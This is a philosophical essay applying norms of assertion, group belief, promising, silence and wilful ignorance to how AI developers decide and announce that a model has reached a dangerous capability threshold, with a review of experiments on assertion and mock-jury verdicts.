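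One reason to agree with him is that people hold jurors responsible for their verdicts, which would be odd if a verdict only reported a state of mind that jurors could not control. Another is that jurors sometimes ought to vote against what they feel. Lackey describes a juror called Raymond, who grew up among racists and has only recently begun to see what was wrong with their views. He hears the case of a rich white man charged with raping a Black woman. Raymond sees that the evidence clearly supports a conviction, but he can't shake the feeling that the man doesn't look like a rapist. He suspects the feeling comes from his upbringing, so he follows the evidence and votes to convict.

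Lackey (2021), in *Norms of criminal conviction*, gives three arguments against making knowledge of guilt the standard for jurors' votes to convict. First, a juror may properly vote to convict without believing that the defendant is guilty. Second, a juror may properly vote for a verdict that turns out to be false, for instance if strong evidence misled her. Third, knowledge is not enough, because a juror could know that the defendant is guilty from evidence that the law does not let her use. Lackey replaces the knowledge norm with a norm of justification.

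A chief executive could easily be in Raymond's position. She may have invested so much in a model that she can't quite believe it is dangerous. If she sees that the tests clearly show it is, and designates it as dangerous, it would be harsh to call her insincere. But under a strict sincerity norm, she is insincere if she publishes "the model meets the threshold".

Ho doubts that Raymond lacks the belief, since Raymond recognises what the evidence supports. But he agrees that a judge's own belief is the wrong thing to ask about, and on his account the judge asks what one would be justified in believing on the admitted evidence. Ho also thinks that jurors can be responsible for beliefs they do not directly control, because they are responsible for the judgements that produce them. He points out that people can accept things, in Cohen's sense, for many practical purposes. To attract investors,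 a company might accept that its model is dangerous, but nobody could conclude that it is dangerous for such a reason.

Like Lackey, Ho thinks that a proper conviction does not require knowledge, and he defends this with an example from the legal scholar Michael Pardo. A woman sues the owner of the only taxi in town after a car hits her, and a video seems to show his taxi. The jury finds against him, and his taxi did hit her. But the jury doesn't know that the town also contains hundreds of cars that look identical to it. Many philosophers would deny that the jurors knew whose car it was, because they could so easily have been wrong. Ho is relieved that they were right. Similarly, a model that can break into hardened systems might do well on a test only because the answers had leaked into its training data. Its developer would not know from the test that the model had this ability, but the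 designation would be correct.

A jury can acquit a defendant without believing that he is innocent. It must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, even if every juror thinks the defendant probably did it. Ross, in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*, explains that a court, unlike a private person, cannot suspend judgement or settle on a 65 per cent probability. In Ho's terms, the evidence may prove guilt, disprove it or do neither, but the court can give only two verdicts.

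Someone has to decide what happens when the evidence shows neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. The law presumes innocence, largely because people have thought it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. With dangerous models, the worse mistake is usually to treat one as safe, so a precautionary designation reverses the default and presumes danger. Ho discusses a similar reversal in Singapore, where anyone caught with more than two grams of diamorphine is presumed to be trafficking.

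Philosophers of law also disagree about whether a high enough probability could justify a conviction by itself. In a case that Ross discusses, ninety-nine of a hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one held back. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but many people would be unwilling to convict any of them on that probability alone. David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre object that requiring something beyond accuracy, such as knowledge, means freeing more guilty people, some of whom will commit further crimes. Littlejohn argues against convicting on statistics in *Truth, Knowledge, and the Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, but he grants that the case for it looks solid if one treats the verdict as a decision under risk and maximises expected value.

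One reason to oppose convicting someone without believing he is guilty is that a conviction blames him, and Ho notes that blaming a person implies believing that he did it. Designating a model as dangerous doesn't blame the model, and a mistaken designation mainly burdens the developer that chose to make it. This argument therefore gives little reason to require belief before a developer adds safeguards. The objection about freeing guilty people is stronger here, because waiting for knowledge would leave more of the dangerous models without safeguards.

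### A developer that gives the capability one chance in five

Suppose a developer's leaders conclude, after careful testing, that a model has a one in five chance of meeting the Critical threshold, and they designate it Critical anyway. That looks sensible, at least if the safeguards are affordable. If they did the same with five such models, they could expect to apply safeguards unnecessarily to about four and to catch one that could break into hardened critical systems.

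If they announce that "the model meets the threshold", they are saying something they don't believe. They think it is probably false, which brings them close to lying. They also lack knowledge, certainty and justified belief, and the claim is not reasonable to believe in Lackey's sense. Ho's judge would reach the same answer, since nobody would be justified in believing the claim on that evidence. Under the truth norm, they did wrong if the claim is false. There is a four in five chance that it is, but they cannot yet find out.

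All these standards give the right result for the sentence, but the wrong one if the developer treats them as conditions for designating the model, because the developer would then have to leave it undesignated and without the extra safeguards. Justified belief is a weaker standard than knowledge but does no better here, because evidence that supports a one-in-five chance falls well short of both.

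Acceptance avoids this problem because the leaders can adopt "this model is Critical" as a premise for planning security and access, whatever probability they give it. But acceptance alone would let them designate a model with a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the threshold, or one they want people to talk about. Calling a designation an acceptance describes what the leaders are doing but doesn't show whether they have a good reason to do it.

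Greenberg's rule handles the case better because it applies to the belief that the leaders acted on, which was that there was one chance in five and that this was high enough to justify the safeguards. If careful testing supports the estimate, they have done nothing wrong. But if somebody made up the figure in a meeting, they have acted on a faulty belief, even if the designation turns out to be correct. How high the chance needs to be is a separate question, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

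The leaders can easily repair the sentence by announcing that they "cannot rule out" the capability. They can believe this, know it and have excellent evidence for it, so they satisfy all the standards that the stronger claim violated. But the standards are now too easy to satisfy, since a developer that has hardly tested its model can use the same words as one that is already convinced of the danger.

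A proposal about conjecture, a different speech act, offers a way to deal with both abuses. According to the survey *Norms of Speech Acts*, Mona Simion holds that one may conjecture something only if one knows that there is some reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe it. A developer could turn this condition into a finding: "we have some evidence that the model meets the threshold, but not enough to conclude that it does". A developer could not honestly publish that sentence if it had no evidence either way, or if it had conclusive evidence, in which case it would have to state the stronger conclusion. A developer that has not finished testing might still have some evidence, for example because a slightly weaker model came close to the threshold. The finding should be an assertion about that evidence rather than a conjecture that the model is dangerous, because a conjecture cannot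 be a lie.

### Whose belief counts in a company

Sincerity norms concern what a speaker believes, and it is not obvious when a company believes something. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, starts from the usual definition, on which a group lies when it asserts something it believes to be false and intends to deceive its audience. In one of his examples, Volkswagen fitted its cars with a device that cheated emissions tests, then denied cheating when evidence of the fraud emerged. If a press officer believed the denial when he read it out, Volkswagen would have been lying even though he was not.

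A group can speak through someone authorized to say that thing on its behalf. An OpenAI engineer who wrote on social media that a model was Critical would be speaking only for herself, while a post on the company's website would be a statement by OpenAI. Marsili also argues that a group can lie without intending to deceive, and he significantly widens the definition's requirement that the group believe its claim is false.

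It is harder to say when a group believes something. The simplest answer is that it believes whatever most of its members believe. Margaret Gilbert holds instead that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to treating it as the group's view. On her account, a hiring committee can believe that a candidate is the best even if every member privately prefers someone else. Christian List and Philip Pettit treat a group's beliefs as the result of whatever procedure it uses to combine its members' judgements, so a group can also hold a view that most of its members reject.

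Lackey objects to Gilbert's account because it would make some lies impossible. If the directors of a tobacco company jointly committed themselves to the view that smoking is harmless because it was good for business, then on Gilbert's account the company would believe it and could sincerely tell the public so. This is a strong objection for anyone who wants to judge a company's honesty. Several critics have also said that Gilbert describes acceptance rather than belief. On Lackey's account, a group believes something only if a significant share of the members with relevant decision-making authority believe it, and their grounds for believing it fit together.

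OpenAI's chief executive can make the final decision alone, so on Lackey's account the company's belief about a model might just be the chief executive's belief. A chief executive who avoided reading the advisory group's report might have no view about the model, and OpenAI could then truthfully say that it did not believe the model was Critical. An evidential norm is harder to escape this way, because the report is part of the company's evidence whether or not the chief executive has read it.

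Sharing the decision among several people can create a different problem, even if they all read everything and vote honestly. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether a model meets OpenAI's first condition for Critical in cybersecurity. They split the condition into two questions. Question A is whether the model can find and build working exploits in many hardened systems, and question B is whether it needs no human help.

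| Member | A: many hardened systems? | B: no human help? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ruth thinks the model can break into many hardened systems, but only if an expert steers it. Lena thinks it works alone but succeeds against only a few such systems. The committee votes two to one that the model can break into many hardened systems and two to one that it works alone, but it also votes two to one against the conclusion that follows.

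This is known as the discursive dilemma. Iuliano shows in *Jury Voting Paradoxes* that it can affect "special verdicts", in which jurors answer separate factual questions and the judge works out the result. The judge may then give a verdict that the jurors would reject.

Theories of group belief give different answers about what the committee believes. If a group believes whatever most of its members believe, the committee holds three views that cannot all be true. For List and Pettit, the answer depends on the procedure: if the committee votes on A and B and lets the conclusion follow, it believes that the model meets the condition, but if it votes only on the conclusion, it believes that the model does not. For Gilbert, the answer depends on what the three members jointly committed themselves to, which the votes alone do not establish.

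On Lackey's account, the committee does not believe that the model meets the condition, because only Omar does. It may not believe that the model falls short either, because although Ruth and Lena both believe that it does, each rejects the other's reason, so their grounds do not fit together. If the company announced that the model met the condition because A and B had both passed, two of the three voters would think the announcement false.

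A single decision-maker can face a similar problem, which philosophers call the lottery paradox and which Iuliano also discusses in connection with juries. Suppose Omar decides alone and thinks A and B are independent and each 70 per cent likely. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. In practice the combined chance is probably higher, because a model skilled enough to break into many hardened systems is also more likely to manage without help.

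Iuliano recommends that juries give an overall verdict and written answers to the separate questions. If the committee did this, the chief executive would see that its members reject the conclusion by two to one, and that Ruth and Lena disagree about why. Running the model without help against many hardened systems might settle both doubts.

The committee should also choose its procedure before anyone votes. A chair who already knows the three members' answers can obtain a designation by counting votes on A and B, or avoid one by counting votes on the conclusion, without anyone saying anything they do not believe.

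## Whether a norm on speaking can reach a designation that is never made

A developer that avoids designating a model as dangerous, whether by choosing a convenient voting procedure or by doing nothing, may make no public statement that anyone could call insincere. The norms in the assertion debate are little help here, because they restrict what people may assert but don't require them to assert anything.

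### Permission and requirement

Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, gives the knowledge, truth, justification and belief norms the same form, in which one "may" assert something "only if" it meets a condition. Turri, in *Knowledge and suberogatory assertion*, calls such norms "discretionary" because they leave speakers free not to assert. A weather forecaster who knows that a storm is coming but says nothing complies with all of them.

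Changing "only if" to "if and only if", as Williamson sometimes does, permits the forecaster to speak whenever the norm's condition is met, but still doesn't require her to. Few philosophers would want a general duty to speak, since it would require people to talk constantly, asserting every truth they knew. *Stick To The Facts*, a defence of the truth norm, calls it implausible that a claim's truth alone could be a reason to assert it.

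One rule that Turri surveys can require speech. Michael Rescorla holds that a speaker whose assertion is challenged must either give a good argument for it or retract it. Suppose a developer announces in March that its model falls short of Critical, and in June outside researchers show the model breaking into hardened systems. Under Rescorla's rule, the developer must defend its March claim or withdraw it. But withdrawing the claim would not designate the model as Critical, and a developer that never made the claim would have nothing to defend or withdraw.

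Greenberg's rule against acting on poorly founded beliefs covers decisions as well as statements, so leaders break it if they withhold a designation because they have convinced themselves, on thin evidence, that a model is harmless. But leaders who know what the model can do and keep quiet to protect a launch do not break it, because their belief about the model is well founded.

Sincerity norms still apply inside a company. OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting its advisory group's decisions and reasoning. If the group records that a model has not crossed a threshold when its members think it has, they have made an insincere assertion, even if the public never reads it. They can avoid insincerity by recording no finding and asking for more research.

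Turri writes about acts that are bad but permissible, such as refusing to swap places in a queue with an older woman whose hip hurts. Withholding a designation may sometimes be such an act. But hiding a model's ability to break into hospital networks seems much worse than discourtesy, so the duty to declare it must come from something other than the norms of assertion.

### The policy as a promise

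A woman doesn't have to phone her sister after a medical appointment. But if she has promised to phone if the news is bad, and it is, she does wrong by staying silent. A developer might take on a duty in the same way, by promising in its safety policy to designate any model that meets a threshold as dangerous.

This assumes that the policy is a promise. People make most promises voluntarily and still have to keep them, so Anthropic (2026) calling its policy a "voluntary framework" doesn't rule this out. OpenAI writes of "meeting our commitments" and wants the public to be able to trust that it follows its framework.

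The argument also assumes that the policy promises the relevant disclosure. OpenAI commits to running automated tests on every covered model before deployment and to publishing results for "major deployments". It does not promise to announce that an unreleased model has reached Critical, although the extra safeguards at that level apply before release. OpenAI seems to have disclosed more than its framework required when it announced in August that it could not rule out the capability in Astra.

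A developer's obligation also depends on how its promise is worded. It might promise to designate a model "if it meets the threshold" or "if we determine that it meets the threshold". Under the second wording, a developer that never makes the determination has no duty to designate, much as someone who promises to phone if she reads bad news has no duty to phone if she leaves the letter unopened. OpenAI's framework combines the two, requiring safeguards for models that "reach" a threshold but letting the company determine which models those are.

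A promise that depends on the promiser's judgment is still binding, although it is harder to prove that it was broken. A man who promises to lend his brother money "if I think you need it" breaks his word if he thinks his brother needs it and keeps the money. Similarly, a developer might promise to designate a model if it judges that the model meets the threshold. If its leaders privately judge that the model does and leave it undesignated, the developer breaks its promise, so their honesty matters even though they have asserted nothing.

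The lack of a deadline is a more serious problem. OpenAI's advisory group "retains discretion over when to request" deep dives, even when automated tests suggest that a model may be close to Critical, and the framework sets no limit on how long they can take. For a model that reaches High, deployment works as a deadline, because the tests and safeguards must come first. A Critical model that stays inside the company may have no such deadline. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to designating Astra, but it is hard to say when a longer delay would have broken a promise. The framework does commit OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but the safeguards may not be ready when the model crosses it.

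A developer can also change the policy. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not keep to similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and holds Anthropic responsible for that.

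Normally only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. A developer that may revise its own policy therefore promises only to follow the current version until it publishes another. If it raised a threshold the day before designating a model, it would keep that promise but let down everyone who had relied on the old threshold.

The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is right as far as sincerity goes, since a company that promises what it does not intend to do is insincere. But each commitment a developer honestly drops leaves critics with less to hold it to when it stays silent.

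### What readers infer from silence

Readers of a safety policy may take the absence of a designation to mean that a model is below the threshold, just as the sister waiting by the phone will probably take silence as good news. If the developer knows otherwise, its silence can mislead them as a false statement would.

Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, sets out Sanford Goldberg's theory that in a cooperative conversation, speakers are normally entitled to assume that a silent listener has not rejected what they said. In Klieber's example, Charly says that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but says nothing, so Charly can fairly assume that Burcu doesn't disagree. Goldberg relies on Paul Grice's principle that people should contribute what the purpose of their conversation requires, which a listener who hides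 an objection fails to do.

The theory fits a press briefing at which a reporter says "so this model is below Critical" and a spokesman who knows this is false takes the next question without correcting the reporter. It fits most corporate silence less well, because the company is not responding to anyone. Goldberg also accepts that the entitlement lapses if the exchange is not cooperative or if the listener has stronger reasons to stay silent. A developer might argue that announcing a dangerous model would encourage thieves to steal it.

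Klieber rejects Goldberg's general rule because silence can also express disagreement, even when none of his exceptions applies. Lackey, in *Silence and Objecting* (2018), objects that Goldberg's theory is disconnected from the actual world. An evaluator who stays silent through a launch event may agree with every word, or she may fear losing her job.

Klieber distinguishes complete silence from leaving something out while saying something else. Developers often do the second, publishing long safety documents that may omit a crucial fact. Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, is more useful for these cases. If a host says that some guests have left, people infer that others are still there, because otherwise he would have said that they had all left. Similarly, if a developer reports that a model has reached High in cybersecurity,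 readers will infer that the model has not reached Critical. If the developer knows that it has, the report misleads them, even though it may contain nothing false. A developer that has not finished testing for Critical can prevent the inference by saying so.

A developer can also deceive people without publishing anything. Goldberg does not regard silence as a speech act, and compares it to cases Grice described, such as framing someone by leaving his handkerchief at the scene of a crime. The person who plants the handkerchief deceives the police without telling them anything. If a developer keeps quiet so that its customers will think a model is below the threshold, it breaks the ordinary moral rule against deception but not a sincerity norm for assertion.

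How much readers can learn from a developer's silence depends on what the developer would otherwise have told them. *The epistemology of absence based inference* builds on Goldberg's idea of "epistemic coverage", which concerns whether a source would supply evidence of the relevant facts. To provide that coverage for a designation, the developer would have to test the model, reach a decision and publish it.

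Suppose a reader gives a model a 20 per cent chance of meeting the threshold, and the developer never designates a model that falls short. If the developer would designate 90 per cent of the models that meet it, silence should reduce the reader's estimate to (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2 per cent. If it would designate only 30 per cent of them, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent. A reader who wrongly assumes the higher rate will therefore put the probability at about a sixth of what it should be.

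This argument awkwardly implies that a developer misleads people less if they have less reason to expect an announcement. If it openly reserves the right to keep its designations secret, nobody should infer much from its silence. A developer also cannot mislead the public about a particular model that nobody outside the company has heard of. However, a revision clause in the small print does not protect a developer that has encouraged readers to expect more than its policy promises, which is why Karnofsky's concession matters.

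### Choosing not to know

A developer that has not tested its model may have no belief to hide about what the model can do. Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) describes a car company's chief executive who suspects that middle managers are doctoring emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead and never to mention the matter to him again. His suspicion is correct, but he can truthfully say that he didn't know.

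On Sarch's account, someone is wilfully ignorant when they seriously suspect that something is true and deliberately fail to take reasonable steps to find out. The suspicion can fall well short of belief. Someone who thinks there is a 30 or 40 per cent chance that a suitcase contains drugs, and deliberately doesn't look, can be wilfully ignorant, but not someone who means to look and forgets, because that failure isn't deliberate.

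Courts often treat wilful ignorance as equivalent to knowledge because they consider it equally blameworthy. Sarch thinks it is equally blameworthy only in some cases, and wants to restrict the doctrine to those. He also argues that a company can count as knowing something when its employees culpably keep one another ignorant of it. That would cover an AI company whose managers withheld worrying test results from its chief executive.

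Leaders who saw a slightly weaker model come close to the threshold, and then cancelled the tests on its successor, would probably meet both of Sarch's conditions. Leaders who never suspected anything would not meet them, even if they should have been suspicious. Treating leaders as though they knew also would not fully solve the problem, because the norms of assertion do not require people to declare what they know. A duty to inquire must therefore be paired with a duty to declare, such as one created by a promise.

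It is more controversial whether people have a duty to gather evidence when they suspect nothing. In *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, Flores and Woodard describe the orthodox view that rationality requires people only to respond properly to the evidence they already have. Stewart Cohen thinks that anyone who says it requires more is confusing rationality with curiosity. Brian Hedden points out that nobody is rationally required to spend the rest of their life reading Wikipedia.

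Flores and Woodard reply that people commonly criticise others as thinkers for being lazy or closed-minded in gathering evidence, which suggests there are standards for doing it. They also suggest that taking a stance on a question may create a duty to look into it. A developer that publicly describes its model as safe has taken such a stance. McWilliams argues in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire* that even the orthodox view implies some duty to inquire, because working out what complex evidence supports can involve gathering more.

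In *We have positive epistemic duties*, McGrath (2025) defends a duty to believe certain things that one's evidence supports, even if one does not fully appreciate how strong that evidence is. This duty would apply to an executive who has read alarming test results and avoids drawing a conclusion.

Orthodox philosophers allow that people can have moral or practical duties to gather evidence, which makes the dispute less important for AI developers. A company building something that might kill thousands of people has an obvious moral reason to test it. But if the orthodox view is right, an evidential norm does not itself require the testing. An evaluator who ran one weak test and believed exactly what it supported would satisfy the norm, so a policy would have to require adequate testing separately.

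A norm that required testing would also have to specify how much is enough. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so further testing could always reveal more. Flores and Woodard allow that people may be able to fulfil the duty to gather evidence in many ways, and that other demands may override it. This is reasonable for ordinary life but gives a developer a lot of room to stop early. OpenAI's promise to test every covered model is more definite, but its advisory group decides which models are covered in ambiguous cases, and testing during development depends on the company's own forecasts of danger.

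### Four kinds of silence

The absence of a designation may look the same to the public in four different situations. A developer that says nothing breaks no sincerity norm for assertion in any of them, but it may do wrong in other ways.

| Situation | Promise in the policy | Rule against misleading | Duty to inquire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and below the threshold | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Tested and undecided | Depends on the wording and any deadline | Broken if the developer lets readers infer that the model is below | Broken if the developer stops while useful, affordable tests remain |
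| Not tested | Broken if the policy promised tests | Broken if the developer lets readers assume that it ran them | Broken if the developer had reason to suspect danger |
| Above the threshold but undeclared | Broken if the policy promised a designation | Broken if the developer lets readers infer that the model is below | Kept |

The rows describe what the developer has good reason to believe about the model, which may differ from what the model can do. If careful tests miss a dangerous capability, the developer belongs in the first row. The public faces the same danger as in the last row, but the developer was unlucky rather than dishonest or careless.

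A developer whose tests are inconclusive can most easily avoid misleading people by publicly saying so, as OpenAI did in August. Whether it must also add safeguards depends on its policy. Waiting to add them breaks a promise to do so whenever the developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, but it does not break a promise worded like Amazon's.

If critics blamed only developers that knew a model was above the threshold and failed to declare it, a developer expecting bad results would have a reason to leave its tests unfinished. It could stay in the second or third row indefinitely, and its leaders could truthfully say they had never concluded that the model was dangerous. A duty to inquire removes much of this advantage, but only if it sets a deadline for reaching a finding.

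## Experiments on assertion, verdicts and false reporting

Philosophers who say that a speaker needs good grounds, or that silence can deceive, mostly rely on their own sense of what is proper. Experiments can test whether other people share it. They can also show how honestly people report when somebody will lose money or liberty as a result, a situation closer to that of a developer deciding whether to designate its own model as dangerous.

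### What people require of an assertion

Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. The inventory is right in one version of the story and wrong in the other. Maria's evidence is equally good in both, so people who care only about a speaker's evidence should judge the two versions alike.

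In *The test of truth* (2013), Turri put this story to 66 people in the United States and asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. The share who said she should not was 3 per cent when the inventory was right and over 80 per cent when it was wrong. Turri concluded that people expect assertions to be true, as the truth norm and the knowledge norm both require. In a follow-up with 92 people, everyone read the version with the mistaken inventory, but Turri first asked some of them whether Maria's belief was reasonable. Of those asked, 68 per cent still said that she shouldn't tell her guest she had the watch.

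Turri then gave 116 people seven possible answers for Maria, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one", with the order reversed when the inventory listed no such watch. When the inventory was wrong, the most common choice was that Maria should say it was probably right. But a surprising number thought she should contradict it. That is odd advice, because Maria has no way of knowing that the inventory is wrong, so she couldn't follow it. These participants seem to have used information from the story that Maria didn't have to pick the answer that would turn out true.

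### Why the studies disagree

The word "should" encourages this. If a friend is about to drive into a traffic jam he can't know about, you might say that he should take the other road, without thinking that he would break any rule by taking his usual one. Reuter and Brössel, in *No Knowledge Required*, suspected that Turri's participants had read "should" in this sense. They gave 213 people a similar story, with an electronic database in place of the inventory, and asked some of them whether Maria was "permitted" to say what she said. The share who accepted her false statement rose from 18.5 to 76.9 per cent.

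Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, checked how people understood the question in Turri's experiment. Graham reports that they reran it and asked the 180 people who said that Maria should not claim to have the watch what they had meant. Half could choose any of three reasons, and 91 per cent of them chose that she would otherwise fail in her intention to tell the truth, while only 10 per cent chose that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to say whether she would also break a rule, and 35 per cent said that she would. So most people meant their answer as advice to Maria, but a sizeable minority had a rule in mind.

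Marsili and Wiegmann then put the question in the past tense, asking what Maria should have said to her guest. By then it is too late to advise her, so the question is more likely to be about a rule. Most people now accepted her false answer.

In *The norm of assertion* (2018), Kneer varied the wording in a story about June, who tells a friend the time from a stopped station clock. In his larger follow-up study, *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (2021), Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has recently switched to a German one.

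| Study | Story | Question | Accepted the false but well-supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri | Watch inventory | Should she say it? | Under 20% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch database, known to make errors | Should she say it? | 18.5% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch database, known to make errors | Was she permitted to? | 76.9% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Watch database, errors unknown to her | Should she say it? | 62.5% |
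| Marsili and Wiegmann | Watch inventory | Should she say it? | 11% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | Watch inventory | Should she have said it? | 77.5% |
| Kneer (2018) | Stopped clock | Should she say it? | 65% |
| Kneer (2018) | Stopped clock | Is it permitted or appropriate? | 85% |
| Kneer (2021) | Colleague's car | Should he say it? | 75–83%, depending on the country |

The wording matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of Kneer's participants accepted false claims even when he asked what the speaker "should" say. The story matters too. One of Reuter and Brössel's participants wrote that Maria "couldn't say for sure without checking her collection". Maria can look for the watch, while Bob can't easily find out what Jill now drives. If people are stricter with Maria because of this difference, they are applying something like a duty to inquire.

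Reuter and Brössel put more weight on Maria's knowledge that her database makes mistakes. Removing that detail raised acceptance to 62.5 per cent in their study. Marsili and Wiegmann also removed it, but 89 per cent of people still thought Maria should not claim to have the watch. Turri has since reported, in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2021), that he could not replicate Reuter and Brössel's result. He now argues that the standard of justification for assertions is itself "deeply truth-sensitive".

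Turri also replies to his critics that people may call a false statement permissible because they want to excuse the speaker. He tested this with a story about Doreen, whose faulty speedometer shows 55 miles per hour, the legal limit, while she is driving at 60. Everyone whose answers he counted had agreed that she was over the limit, yet only 49 per cent said there was any sense in which it was incorrect to drive at that speed. Similarly, 46 per cent said there was a sense in which it was incorrect for a man to tell his guests about a rare coin in his library, unaware that a thief had just taken it. If people deny that Doreen broke a rule when she plainly did, they may also deny that a speaker broke one by saying something false.

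Marsili and Wiegmann therefore gave the people who had accepted Maria's false answer the option of saying that she had broken the rules of conversation inadvertently. Of 155 people, 139 said that she had not broken them. A later version asked about Maria's responsibility instead of rules, and 26 per cent of those who found her answer permissible said that she had a responsibility to tell the truth but was excusable. Kneer and Marsili, two of Turri's critics, conclude in their review *The truth about assertion and retraction* that people require speakers to have good reasons for what they say rather than to be right. I think the evidence favours their view, although the 26 per cent result suggests that some people called Maria's answer permissible because they excused her.

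The evidence is much clearer for claims that lack good grounds. In another of Kneer's 2021 experiments, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate her flight to Paris leaves from. In one version he finds the flight on the departures list before answering, and in the other he can't find it but tells her gate 24 on a hunch. Between 96 and 99 per cent of people in the three countries accepted his answer when he had read the list. When he had only a hunch, 12 per cent accepted it in the United States, 7 per cent in Germany and 2 per cent in Japan. Most participants thought Carlos believed what he said, so they were not objecting to a lie.

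Being right by luck does not help a speaker much either. In one of Reuter and Brössel's stories, Maria has forgotten buying a Rolex and says she does not have one, which happens to be true because a burglar has just stolen it. Only about a quarter of people thought she was permitted to say this, compared with 91 per cent when she remembered the watch and wrongly said it was in her safe. Kneer and Marsili also describe 2023 experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella in which confident speakers lost credibility for claims that were true but unjustified, but not for claims that were justified but false.

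A developer that announced "the model meets the threshold" after careful tests, and later turned out to be wrong, could therefore expect most people to accept that it had been entitled to say so. It could not expect this if it had relied on a hunch, however sincere its leaders were. But participants in these experiments knew exactly what evidence the speaker had. People who read a designation usually don't, so they may be unable to tell whether it rests on a hunch or on careful testing. The speakers in the stories also had nothing to gain from a particular answer, and their words didn't give anything an official status.

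### Lies that are not assertions

If people call only false assertions lies, a developer could avoid being accused of lying by choosing another kind of speech act. Marsili tested whether people think promises can be lies too, using stories in which a character called Coco makes a promise to Baba. Among 166 people in the United States, 95 per cent said Coco lied when he neither intended to keep his promise nor expected to. When he intended to repair Baba's car but thought he would probably fail, 73 per cent still called the promise a lie.

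In one case, Coco promises not to drink. He does not intend to keep the promise, but he believes that he almost certainly will. About 90 per cent of participants said that he had lied. Marsili later gave participants the option of calling the promise deceptive as well, in case they had said "lie" only because they had no other way to criticise Coco, and 92 per cent still called it a lie.

This fits Austin's view of the hollow declaration of war. It also counts against the puzzle's first premise, that sincerity norms apply only to speech that expresses a belief. A defender could reply that a promise expresses a belief as well as an intention, but Coco had that belief, so people must have faulted him for something else. A developer that announces safeguards it does not intend to apply is in much the same position as Coco.

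People can also lie by taking something false for granted. Suppose Harry knows that John doesn't own a Mercedes but wants Rosa to think he does, so he asks her, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, found that ordinary speakers called such questions lies even when they could call them misleading or deceptive instead. They judged orders, exclamations and wishes with false assumptions built into them the same way. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a question can mislead but can't be a lie.

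A developer could do this without declaring that a model meets a threshold. "Access to our first Critical model opens on Monday" presupposes that the model is Critical. If the developer's leaders think it isn't and want to impress customers, many people would probably call the announcement a lie.

In *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?*, a study of 300 people, participants thought that a person could lie by implying something false, or even by an action without words. They were more inclined to call something a lie the more the deceiver seemed committed to the false claim. On this view, a developer that reports that a model has reached High, knowing that it has reached Critical, might be lying, not just misleading readers. But Viebahn and colleagues found that people distinguish clear cases of misleading from lies, so critics can't assume the public would call every misleading omission a lie.

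None of these experiments tested a declaration, though it would be easy to do. Participants could read about the bribed umpire and the manager who fires an excellent worker, then say whether each lied. Searle's account predicts they would say the umpire lied and the manager didn't. For now, the best evidence comes from promises. Like designations, promises create obligations, but anyone can make a promise.

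### When a verdict carries a cost

The consequences of a designation for a developer might affect what its leaders find. Turri ran a small test of whether stakes change what people think a speaker should say. He told each of 105 people that the question about the Rolex came from a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor. In these groups, 71, 65 and 74 per cent respectively said that Maria should not make the false claim, and the differences were not significant. But each group had only about 35 people, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test also raised the stakes of making a false claim, whereas a developer may face serious consequences for correctly declaring its model dangerous.

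Mock juries are a closer comparison, because a guilty verdict brings a penalty whether or not it is correct. The psychologist Norbert Kerr varied the penalty in *Severity of Prescribed Penalty and Mock Jurors' Verdicts* (1978) and found that people were less likely to convict when it was more severe, which he attributed to their demanding more proof. Jonathan Freedman and colleagues looked for the same effect in *Severity of Penalty, Seriousness of the Charge, and Mock Jurors' Verdicts* (1994) and did not find it. Together these studies give little reason to expect a large or reliable effect on people who have no personal stake in the verdict.

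Even when a penalty shifts verdicts, the jurors need not be dishonest. Suppose a juror thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. To minimise expected harm, she should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or about 91 per cent. If a harsher sentence makes a wrongful conviction twenty times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 per cent. A juror who is 93 per cent sure of guilt would convict under the lighter sentence and acquit under the harsher one, with the same belief about what the defendant did.

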